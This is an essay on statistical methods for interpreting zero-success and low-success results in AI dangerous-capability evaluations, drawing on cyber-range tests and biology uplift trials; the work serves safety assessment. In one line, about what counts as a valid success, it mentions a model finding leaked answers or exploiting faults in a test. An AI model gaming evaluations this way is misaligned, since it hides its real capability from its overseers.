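With ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.26, which was also the limit for Anthropic's trial with ten biologists. The right-CD support for "p is at most p0" is the confidence level at which the upper bound equals p0. For this result, the support is 65% for p0 = 0.10 and 95% for p0 = 0.26.

Statistical software may report a different number for the same data. The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error probability on each side, and its upper end for 0 of 10 is 0.31. The usual normal approximation fails because an observed rate of zero makes its standard error zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.

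Without a computer, evaluators can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is about 1 − e^(−3/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. For 100 failures the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. For ten failures it gives 30% instead of 26%, and for three it gives 100% instead of 63%, which is useless. The rule is cautious because its bound is always higher than the exact one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies the risk from AI agents that act over many steps, traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

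For AISI's two unsuccessful models, the bound makes some true success rates unlikely but cannot exclude others. If Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 30%, the rate observed for Mythos Preview, it would have failed all ten attempts less than 3% of the time. But ten failures cannot exclude a true rate of 20%, as the earlier examples showed. The count of zero also omits partial progress. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, but a model that never got past the first step would have received the same score and the same support.

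Larger suites have the same problem at lower thresholds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark with 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, the right CD gives a support of 0.995 for a harm rate of at most 1%, but only 0.41 for at most 0.1% and 0.05 for at most 0.01%. The ordinary p-value would be 1 at all three thresholds. The support values agree with Kaur's conclusion that existing benchmarks are big enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

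*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* argues that a record without successes limits the risk of a whole campaign only when evaluators also model how each failure affects the attacker. If a failed break-in alerts the defenders and ends the campaign, an upper bound of 26% per attempt means at most a 26% risk. If the attacker can keep trying after failures with the same model, a 26% success rate per attempt would lead to a success within ten attempts about 95% of the time.

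### Support as a range

Another option, based on Hannig and Xie's construction, is to report both the left and right CDs. The data place p between two neighbouring random draws. If both draws are on the same side of p0, p must be on that side too. If p0 falls between them, the data don't determine whether p is above or below it.

Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence, assigns three probabilities in these cases, one for a claim, one against it, and one for "do not know". For the claim "p is at most p0", the probability for is the right-CD support, and the probability against is 1 minus the left-CD support. The "do not know" probability is the difference between the two CDs at p0. It equals Pr(T = k), the chance that a model with p = p0 would produce exactly the observed count.

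| Result | Threshold p0 | For "at most p0" | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 10% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 of 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 1 of 10 | 1% | below 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 10 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The right CD is therefore a lower limit on support and the left CD an upper limit. An ordinary p-value adds the whole undecided share to the support for safety. For 0 successes in 10 and a threshold of 1%, the p-value is 1, and nine tenths of it is undecided. The upper limit corresponds to plausibility in Martin and Liu's account.

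The lower limit also combines sensibly across tests. Hannig and Xie show that combining it across several samples with a common success rate gives the same answer as pooling the samples. Two suites with 0 successes out of 10 each therefore count as one suite with 0 out of 20, and the right-CD support for "p is at most 10%" rises from 0.65 to 0.88. The ordinary p-value is already 1 for each suite, so combining them cannot raise it.

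Thornton and Xie similarly use the pair to build confidence intervals, taking the lower end from the left CD and the upper end from the right CD. This guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. Melilli and Veronese identify this as the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval and object that it is too wide. Their middle CD gives shorter intervals, but its upper bound can be too low when there are no successes. For 0 of 10, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 17% instead of 26%. A model with a true rate just above 17% would fail all ten attempts about 15% of the time, so the bound would be wrong three times as often as the nominal 5%.

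### One success in ten

Suppose the model succeeds once in ten attempts, and the threshold is still 10%. The ordinary p-value for "p is at most 10%" is the chance of at least one success, 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. This is more than 0.5, so on the support reading the data would support the claim that the ability is below the danger level, even though the model did the dangerous task once.

"The success rate is at most 10%" and "the model can't do it" are different claims. One valid success refutes the second but is compatible with the first, since a true rate of 5% would often produce it. A success is valid if graders confirmed it and the model did not find a leaked answer or exploit a fault in the test. The hypothesis that the success rate is zero then has a p-value of exactly 0, because a model with that rate never succeeds. Kaur similarly distinguishes a reproduced harmful output, which is strong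 evidence that a model can produce it, from a run of failures, which barely changes the odds when the output is rare.

The right-CD support for 0 of 10 is also 0.65, because the left CD for any number of successes is the same as the right CD for one success fewer. A reader who sees "support of 0.65 from ten attempts" cannot tell whether the model failed every time or succeeded once, unless the evaluators name the CD they used.

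For 1 success in 10 attempts, the right CD gives the null support of only 0.26, and the reversed null has a p-value of 0.74. The one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on the success rate are 0.5% and 39%. Even the lower bound matters if an attacker can try many times, because at 0.5% per attempt, 300 independent attempts have about a 79% chance of at least one success.

Mythos Preview took over the entire simulated network in three of ten attempts. With a threshold of 10%, the p-value is 0.07, so an evaluator who looked only for significance would report no significant evidence that the success rate exceeds 10%. Reading the p-value as support for a success rate of at most 10% works better here, because a support of 0.07, or 0.01 from the right CD, is plainly low and an evaluator is unlikely to mistake it for a sign of safety.

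The rule for stopping the test can also change the result. Suppose the evaluators had planned to stop at the first success, and it came on the tenth attempt. The data are again one success and nine failures, and the ordinary p-value for "p is at most 10%" is again 0.65. But the p-value of the reversed null is now the probability that a model at the threshold would need ten attempts or more, which is 0.9^9 = 0.39 instead of 0.74. The lower limit on support for "p is at most 10%" therefore rises from 0.26 to 0.61. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* compares the same two designs and notes that they give different p-values and confidence densities. Evaluators therefore have to say in advance when they will stop. With no successes the difference disappears, because the p-value of the reversed null after ten failures is 0.35 under either plan.

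### Which distribution each side would choose

Only the left CD exactly meets Liu and colleagues' definition of a p-value, because no other choice limits false positives for "p is at most p0" in small samples. They call this limit a primary concern when designing a test. That priority makes sense if calling a harmless model dangerous is the more serious mistake. A developer who wanted to clear a model would also get the highest number from the left CD, and could truthfully describe it as the standard p-value.

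An evaluator who worries about missing a danger would choose the right CD. If they declare the ability absent only when its support for "p is at most p0" reaches 0.95, they will wrongly clear at most 5% of models whose true rate is p0 or higher. With the left CD and the same rule, they would clear a model with a true rate of 10% in 35% of evaluations with ten attempts, and in 90% of evaluations with one attempt. The middle CD falls between the two. After 20 failures, its support for "p is at most 10%" is 0.96, which is enough to clear the model, but a model with a true rate of 10% fails 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

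In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which was designed to test attacks on industrial control systems. With no successes, the ordinary p-value for "p is at most p0" was 1, whatever the number of attempts or the threshold. AISI warned against reading the failure as inability, because the model had got stuck in the parts of the network that ran ordinary office technology. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may simply have been more capable, so this result does not prove that the earlier one had a high success rate. But a support value of 1 is the highest possible, so it left no room for doubt about the earlier version.

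Melilli and Veronese recommend the middle CD as the more impartial choice between two hypotheses, except when the problem strongly suggests that one hypothesis should count as true "until proven otherwise". In that case, evaluators should pick the CD whose support for that hypothesis equals its ordinary p-value. For a dangerous capability, the hypothesis to presume is that the danger is present. Under their rule, an evaluator who sees 0 successes in 10 attempts should therefore report a support of 0.65 for "p is at most 10%", which carries the same information as a p-value of 0.35 for the reversed null.

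## Computing support from a controlled trial with few successes

Unlike a task suite, which produces one count of successes, an uplift trial produces two, and evaluators have to judge the difference between them. If the task is hard, both counts can be very small. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices, the largest of its kind at the time. Four of the 77 people who could use language models completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-sided p-value of 0.759. On the confidence-distribution account, "no uplift" therefore has a support of 0.76.

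### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a list of goals but no instructions. The five tasks used low-risk materials to model the route to building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring liquids. Participants then had to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a sample of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks.

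One group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, and the staff who graded the samples did not know who was in which group. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which kept the two groups as they were originally assigned.

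The trial was designed to detect uplift and had no margin below which uplift would count as absent. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Recomputing the p-value

The reported p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, as in the invented 40-person trial earlier. Given nine successes in total, the one-sided test adds up the probabilities of all splits that put four or more in the model group.

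| Successes in the model group, out of nine | Chance of this split if there is no uplift | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 4 (observed) | 25% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.02 |

The observed split has a 25% chance of occurring, and the p-value includes all of it. The right confidence distribution (CD) leaves it out, which lowers the support for "no uplift" from 0.76 to 0.51. The p-value of the opposite hypothesis, that the models helped or made no difference, is 0.49, so the data hardly favour either direction.

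The values 0.76 and 0.51 differ because nine successes can split in only ten ways, so each split accounts for a large share of the probability. The gap shrinks with more successes. In the cell-growing task, 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, for a p-value of 0.059. The observed split has a probability of only about 3%, but leaving it out would lower the p-value to about 0.03, which many readers would call significant.

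Hong and colleagues originally planned a two-proportion z-test, which relies on a normal approximation. They switched to Fisher's test because there were so few successes, and did so before they knew who was in which group. The switch was sound, but the z-test would have given 0.64, so switching raised the support for "no uplift" by 0.12 without any change in the data.

The table also shows how much the p-value depends on one or two successes. If one success had been in the model group instead of the internet group, the p-value would have been 0.51, and if two had, it would have been 0.25. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". With nine successes in all, the result would have been significant only if at least eight had been in the model group.

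### What the interval leaves open

The risk ratio's interval includes effects ranging from cutting novices' success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Many people would find uplift near the upper end worrying, so the trial does not show that uplift is absent.

Evaluators can test a particular size of uplift by making it the null hypothesis. For Fisher's test, the odds ratio is a convenient measure of uplift. It is the odds of success (successes per failure) in the model group divided by the odds in the internet group. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a success rate of 12.3% with models, and an odds ratio of 3 means 17.4%.

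| Hypothesis | Support, left CD (ordinary p-value) | Support, right CD | P-value of the reversed null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio at most 1 (no uplift) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Odds ratio at most 2 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Odds ratio at most 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The reversed null, that the odds ratio is at least 2, has a p-value of 0.15, so a doubling of the odds remains plausible. The ordinary p-value of 0.96 for "at most 2" is therefore weaker support than it looks. The trial very nearly rejects an odds ratio of 3 at the 0.05 level, and it rejects anything much larger.

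The answer changes if evaluators measure uplift as a difference. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This excludes an uplift of ten points but still allows a doubling of the success rate, because the rate without models was so low. If many people might attempt the threat, an increase from 6% to 12% could matter a great deal, so evaluators would need to justify a margin in percentage points separately.

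The trial gives better evidence of how often novices succeed with models than of how much the models help. Four successes in 77 give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 11.5% on the success rate. This bound doesn't depend on a comparison with the internet group, but it applies only to the trial's conditions. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and allowed eight weeks, so a real attacker might do better or worse.

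### Power before and after the trial

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated from pilot work that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. They needed about 75 people in each group to have 90% power to detect that difference, and they got that many. But the tasks were much harder than expected, which left too few successes to compare.

The choice of scale also determines whether the trial ruled out the planned effect. That effect is 21.6 points as a difference, far above the interval's upper end of 6.9, but 2.15 as a risk ratio, which is inside the interval for the ratio.

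After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the success rate in the internet group. They report about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures look somewhat high. Repeating the calculation for the one-sided Fisher test that the trial used, with a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, gives about 24% and 59%. If the models doubled the odds of success, the trial would have produced a non-significant result about three times in four.

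Statisticians often object to power computed after the fact, mainly to "observed power", which assumes that the true effect equals the estimate. For a given test, observed power depends only on the p-value. In a one-sided z-test at the 0.05 level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.759 always gives about 1%. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, and reporting that power adds no information beyond the p-value.

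Hong and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they chose effect sizes of 2 and 3 instead of using their estimate. Their calculation is useful because it shows how often a trial like this would miss an effect of either size. But it still relies on the success rate in the internet group, which comes from five successes and has a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. The power figure would also be the same whether four people in the model group had succeeded or forty. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is the better guide to which effects remain plausible.

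### From 0.76 for no uplift to 78% for uplift

The same paper reports a 78% probability that the language models helped with the three core tasks. This figure comes from a Bayesian model that uses the results of all five tasks, including those of people who finished only some of them. The model assumes that the effects of having a language model are related across tasks, so a clear result on one task shifts the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35.

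The table shows the results of the different calculations on one scale. The flat-prior figure comes from treating every success rate in each group as equally plausible before the trial.

| Calculation | Data | Support or probability for "no uplift" on the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test, observed split included | Nine full completions | 0.76 |
| Z-test, as first planned | Nine full completions | 0.64 |
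| Bayesian probability, flat prior | Nine full completions | 0.64 |
| Fisher's test, observed split left out | Nine full completions | 0.51 |
| Pooled Bayesian model | All five tasks | 0.22 |

A Bayesian analysis of only the nine completions would put the probability of uplift at about 36%, so most of the change in the result comes from the other data rather than from the Bayesian method. In those data, the model group did better at four of the five tasks. Success rates with and without models were 82% and 78% for measuring liquids, 69% and 55% for growing cells, 18% and 12% for producing the virus, and 10% and 7% for measuring RNA. The model group did worse only in assembling DNA, with 16% against 18%.

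The main outcome also depended on whether the same people succeeded at the hardest tasks. In the model group, 12 people assembled the DNA and 14 produced the virus, but only four completed every required task. In the internet group, 14 assembled the DNA and only nine produced the virus, but five completed every required task. Overlaps this small depend partly on chance, and the pooled statistical model smooths out that variation.

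The 78% depends on the assumption that the effects on different tasks are related. If language models are good at helping people grow cells but bad at helping them assemble DNA, success at the first task is little evidence that they help people complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished. They compared four versions of the statistical model and picked the one that best predicted held-out data. The others gave similar pooled estimates, though they differed on individual tasks. A 78% probability is in any case modest, since it leaves a 22% chance that the language models did not help.

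For a new task of the same kind, the model predicts a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift per task is likely to be modest and probably no more than 2.6-fold. This claim of absence is better than one based on the p-value because it includes an upper limit.

The researchers also split the last four tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the control group got at least that far. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because they involve the same people and anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this ordering puts the probability that language models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This evidence is suggestive, though some early steps required little more than starting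 a task or asking for materials.

People with models also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates for this task were 80% and 62% (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who stayed in each group may differ in ways that random assignment would have balanced. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. This is reasonable when missing a danger is the more serious error, but it makes one significant result among many weak evidence on its own.

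### How commentators read the result

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% success without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

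After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some reduction was reasonable because so few novices succeeded, not because the p-value was large. If 27% of novices with models could complete the tasks under these conditions, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. The forecasters learned that novices with mid-2025 models seldom succeed, but the models may still have helped.

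A senior author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), called the result very informative because it surprised experts and gave them a baseline for what novices can do. The same writer warned that such trials may underestimate what models can do in practice. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. People may also get better at using models, or build tools that make the models more useful.

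Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to language models "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, but add that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show. In the abstract, they write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That wording is defensible if the effect is measured as a difference in percentage points, but less so if it is measured as a ratio, which could be as high as 2.6. Active Site told general readers that there was probably no large effect and gave a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. This range matches the one from the pooled Bayesian model and is narrower than the interval from the main comparison.

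The reason the models failed to help more affects how long the result will stay relevant. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reasons to doubt some people's conclusion that the result proves laboratory work depends on hands-on skill no chatbot can teach. They used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any practical work. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 77 people in the model group with requesting the correct pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

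According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This suggests that bad advice from models accounted for some of the failures, though better advice might not have raised everyone else to the same rate, since the 29 may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could show more uplift. If they are right, the null result reflects a limitation of mid-2025 models that has already begun to disappear.

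### A large effect on text-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a large and significant effect on tasks that people can do at a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They used many of the same models as the Active Site participants. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test about human pathogens, the average score was 41% with models and 10% without.

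Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Ten participants did most of the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models, and a few people found some test questions online. These design weaknesses are unlikely to explain an effect of this size. On one set of tasks, however, people with models scored slightly lower than those without, at 53% against 58%. Everyone in that test had received the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the benefit of using models.

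The difference between the two studies seems to be real, rather than a result of the laboratory trial having too little power to detect a similar effect. If models had raised the odds of completing the core tasks by a factor of 4.16, four or fewer of the nine successes would have been in the model group only about 2% of the time. When a model can answer a written question correctly, its user can gain much of that ability, but growing cells or assembling DNA also requires the user to ask the right questions, notice mistakes and carry out the work.

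*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two studies as complementary and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It notes that neither study covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This gap is important because the Active Site result would offer little reassurance in that case. The commentary mistakenly presents the laboratory trial's 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in progress through the steps, when it is the predicted ratio of success rates on a typical task.

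### Combining small trials

We can't conclude much from a single trial with nine successes, but we might from several such trials together. The confidence-distribution account is useful here because it provides a general method for combining results. Singh, Xie and Strawderman developed this method in their 2005 paper on combining information from independent sources.

Suppose k independent trials estimate the same uplift θ, and trial i has the confidence distribution Hᵢ. For each possible value of θ, evaluators convert Hᵢ(θ) to a score on the standard normal scale, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Hᵢ(θ)). They then take a weighted sum and convert it back:

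H(θ) = Φ( (w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ) / √(w₁² + … + wₖ²) ).

This works because, at the true uplift, each Hᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each zᵢ is a standard normal variable. Dividing the weighted sum by the square root gives another standard normal variable, so H at the true uplift is also spread evenly. H is therefore a confidence distribution, and evaluators can read intervals and support values from it as before. If the individual distributions are normal and each weight is 1 divided by the trial's standard error, the formula matches a standard meta-analysis that assumes one common effect.

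In the invented 40-person trial, the normal approximation gives "uplift is at most 0" a support of 0.14, which corresponds to a score of −1.08. If three separate trials each had this result, the combined score would be −1.08 × √3, or −1.87, and the support would fall to 0.03. Together, the three non-significant results would be significant evidence that the model helps, although someone who counted them as three failures to find an effect would conclude that it doesn't.

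When successes are rare, one group may have none. The estimated odds ratio is then zero or infinite, and its standard error cannot be calculated. Researchers often add half a success to each cell of the table or discard the trial. A confidence distribution for the odds ratio needs neither step, because it is calculated from the exact probability of each way the successes could be divided between the groups. If two of ten people succeed with a model and none of ten succeed without it, Fisher's one-sided test gives a non-significant p-value of 0.24.

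The normal-score formula is only approximate for counts, and it fails when a support is exactly 0 or 1, because the score is then infinite. An exact alternative adds up the successes in the model groups across all the trials and compares that total with what a given odds ratio would produce. This preserves the limit on false positives.

If nobody succeeds in either group, the trial provides no information about the odds ratio in the exact calculation. Zero successes can be split between the groups in only one way, whether the model is useless or multiplies the odds by a hundred. The left CD gives a support of 1 to every hypothesis of the form "the odds ratio is at most some value", and the right CD gives 0.

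The same trial does contain information about the difference in success rates. With no successes among ten people using the model, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 26%, so the uplift can't plausibly exceed 26 points. If a second such trial also has no successes, the bound for all 20 people is 14%. Discarding these trials would lose evidence that a dangerous level of success is absent. To use that evidence, evaluators have to state their claim as a difference or a success rate, not as a ratio.

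The method requires independent trials that estimate the same quantity, a valid confidence distribution for each trial, and weights that evaluators choose without looking at which ones give the preferred answer. Evaluators also need all the trials, including any that a developer did not publish. If the true effect varies from trial to trial, they can estimate an average effect instead, but they need enough trials to measure the variation.

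Existing uplift trials measure very different quantities. RAND scored teams' attack plans, OpenAI scored individuals' written answers, and Anthropic counted critical failures in experts' protocols. The models used date from 2023 to 2026. Anthropic's 2024 pilot did take place in a laboratory, but it had only eight participants and used easier procedures, so it would add very little to the 153 in Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues found only small or short studies among the earlier laboratory work.

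Evaluators could still combine the p-values from different kinds of trials to test the hypothesis that models gave no uplift in any of them. Rejecting that hypothesis would show that a model gave uplift in at least one trial. But a large combined p-value would not limit the size of the uplift in any trial, so it would not be useful evidence of absence.

Repeated trials with the same design are more promising. METR has proposed running them about every six months and puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, much of it for work that a second trial would not have to repeat in full. If a second trial with the same tasks and models had exactly the same result, combining the two trials would lower the p-value for "the odds ratio is at least 2" from 0.15 to 0.04, which would rule out a doubling of the odds at the 0.05 level. The gap between the left and right CDs for "no uplift" would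 also narrow, from 0.25 to 0.17.

Pooling results from different years is risky because models improve. A null result from 2025, pooled with a trial of newer models, would lower the combined estimate and could hide an uplift that had only just appeared. Evaluators should therefore pool trials run in several laboratories at about the same time, and keep each generation of models separate.

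## Checking the assumptions: repeated runs, choice of tasks and elicitation

Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on each of ten hacking tasks, and all 100 attempts fail. With the right CD, which leaves the observed count out of the tail, the claim "the success rate is at most 5%" has a support of 0.99. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, that the tasks resemble what an attacker would try, and that the test draws out the model's full ability. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the proper support may be far lower, but the evaluators can't tell that from the 100 failures alone.

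### Ten tasks, ten runs each

A model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, because the task is just as hard the second time. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if two runs of the same task agree no more often than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. If evaluators run each task m times, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be with independent attempts, by a factor called the design effect:

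design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With ten runs per task and a correlation of r = 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 5.5, so 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent runs.

| Correlation r | 100 runs count as | Right-CD support for "p is at most 5%" | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
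| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 0.49 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 26% |

Running the same ten tasks more often barely helps. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by r, which is 20 when r is 0.5, so the support stays below about 0.64 however many runs are added. A hundred unrelated tasks, run once each, would give the full 0.99.

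The design effect is based on variances, so it is only an approximation when the model never succeeds. The exact support depends on how success rates differ between tasks. For r = 0.5, the worst case is a model that succeeds about half the time on roughly one task in ten and never on the others. Such a model would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, so the support is at least 0.63, slightly higher than the table's 0.60.

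Real correlations can be higher than 0.5. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Across 14 models, the median r was 0.74 and the range was 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The problems were short, and the models ran at a setting that makes their answers less random than usual. The correlation may be lower in a long simulated attack, where one early mistake can ruin a run.

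Zhou and colleagues advise evaluators to run each task two or three times to measure r, then spend the rest of the budget on new tasks. But in their data, five runs per problem would be best if creating a new problem cost about 88 times as much as running it once. The ratio could well be that high for a dangerous-capability task that experts have to build by hand.

If evaluators only want to know the average success rate on these ten tasks, all 100 runs count in full. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency, calls this average benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the rate on the wider set of similar questions. Zhou and colleagues found that treating every run as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the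 fixed set. A claim that a model lacks an ability is about new problems, since no attacker will face exactly the ten tasks in the test.

### Getting r from somewhere else

Evaluators estimate r by comparing how much results vary between tasks with how much they vary between runs of the same task. If every run fails, both are zero, so the data contain no information about r.

The usual error bars fail for the same reason. Much of the recent work on them starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. But the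 clustered formula uses each score's distance from the average, so if every score is zero, the standard error is zero too.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on a normal approximation are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. For independent questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works when the score is zero. When they simulated several methods for grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate was accurate at every sample size.

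For ten tasks with ten failed runs each, that model gives a probability of about 0.65 that the success rate on new tasks is at most 5%. This is close to the 0.60 from the design effect, but it depends heavily on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues' default settings give r a prior mean of about 0.6, and data containing only failures can do little to correct that.

A better source for r is other models' results on the same tasks, or the same model's results on easier ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether such borrowed values work. In one test, 100 school mathematics problems came from either 100 templates or ten. The average score varied about 3.5 times as much with ten templates, and Qiu predicted this almost exactly from a pilot with 15 other questions. In another test, which used software repairs from 12 code repositories, results from ten earlier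 AI systems predicted the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

The correlation was 0.74 for problems from one template but about 0.04 for tasks from one repository, so evaluators can't safely assume a standard value. It also varied between AI systems, from 0.007 to 0.073 in the software test. A value estimated from models that sometimes succeed may not apply to a model that never does. Evaluators should report the support for absence across a range of plausible correlations, as in the table above.

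Hierarchical models handle several layers of grouping at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built one such framework, *HiBayES*, at AISI and designed it to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It estimates success rates for runs within tasks and tasks within domains, and lets results in one group inform the estimates for the others. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of tasks.

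For a null result, the main benefit is that a few successes on easier tasks can help estimate r and the likely rate on harder ones. This requires an assumption about how the tasks are related, and the 78% probability of uplift in the Active Site trial also depended on such an assumption.

### What the tasks stand for

Even a perfect interval applies only to tasks like those in the suite. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model has the same budget.

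A suite's success rate is also an average over its tasks, but attackers can choose their targets. If a suite covers twenty kinds of target equally and a model always succeeds against one kind and never against the rest, its average is 5%. An attacker who discovers which kind is vulnerable can use the model against only that kind and succeed every time.

A suite may also contain many tasks that have little to do with the threat. If only 20 of 100 independent tasks resemble it and the model fails all 100, only 20 of those failures are evidence about the threat. The support for "p is at most 5%" is then 0.64, and the upper bound is 14% instead of 3%. Adding more irrelevant tasks would raise the support for the suite as a whole without strengthening the claim about the threat.

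Task difficulty also matters. If the tasks are harder than a real attack, a model could fail all of them and still be dangerous. If they are easier, failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but success doesn't show that it could carry out the attack. An inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause harm, therefore needs tasks no harder than the real attack.

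*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the security company Irregular, proposes plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty. The curve usually has an easy zone where the model nearly always succeeds, a middle zone where its success rate drops, and a hard zone where it almost never succeeds. Irregular suggests finding the difficulty at which success falls to a set rate, such as 10%, and comparing that level with what a particular attack requires. Evaluators can't find this level if every task in the suite is in the hard zone.

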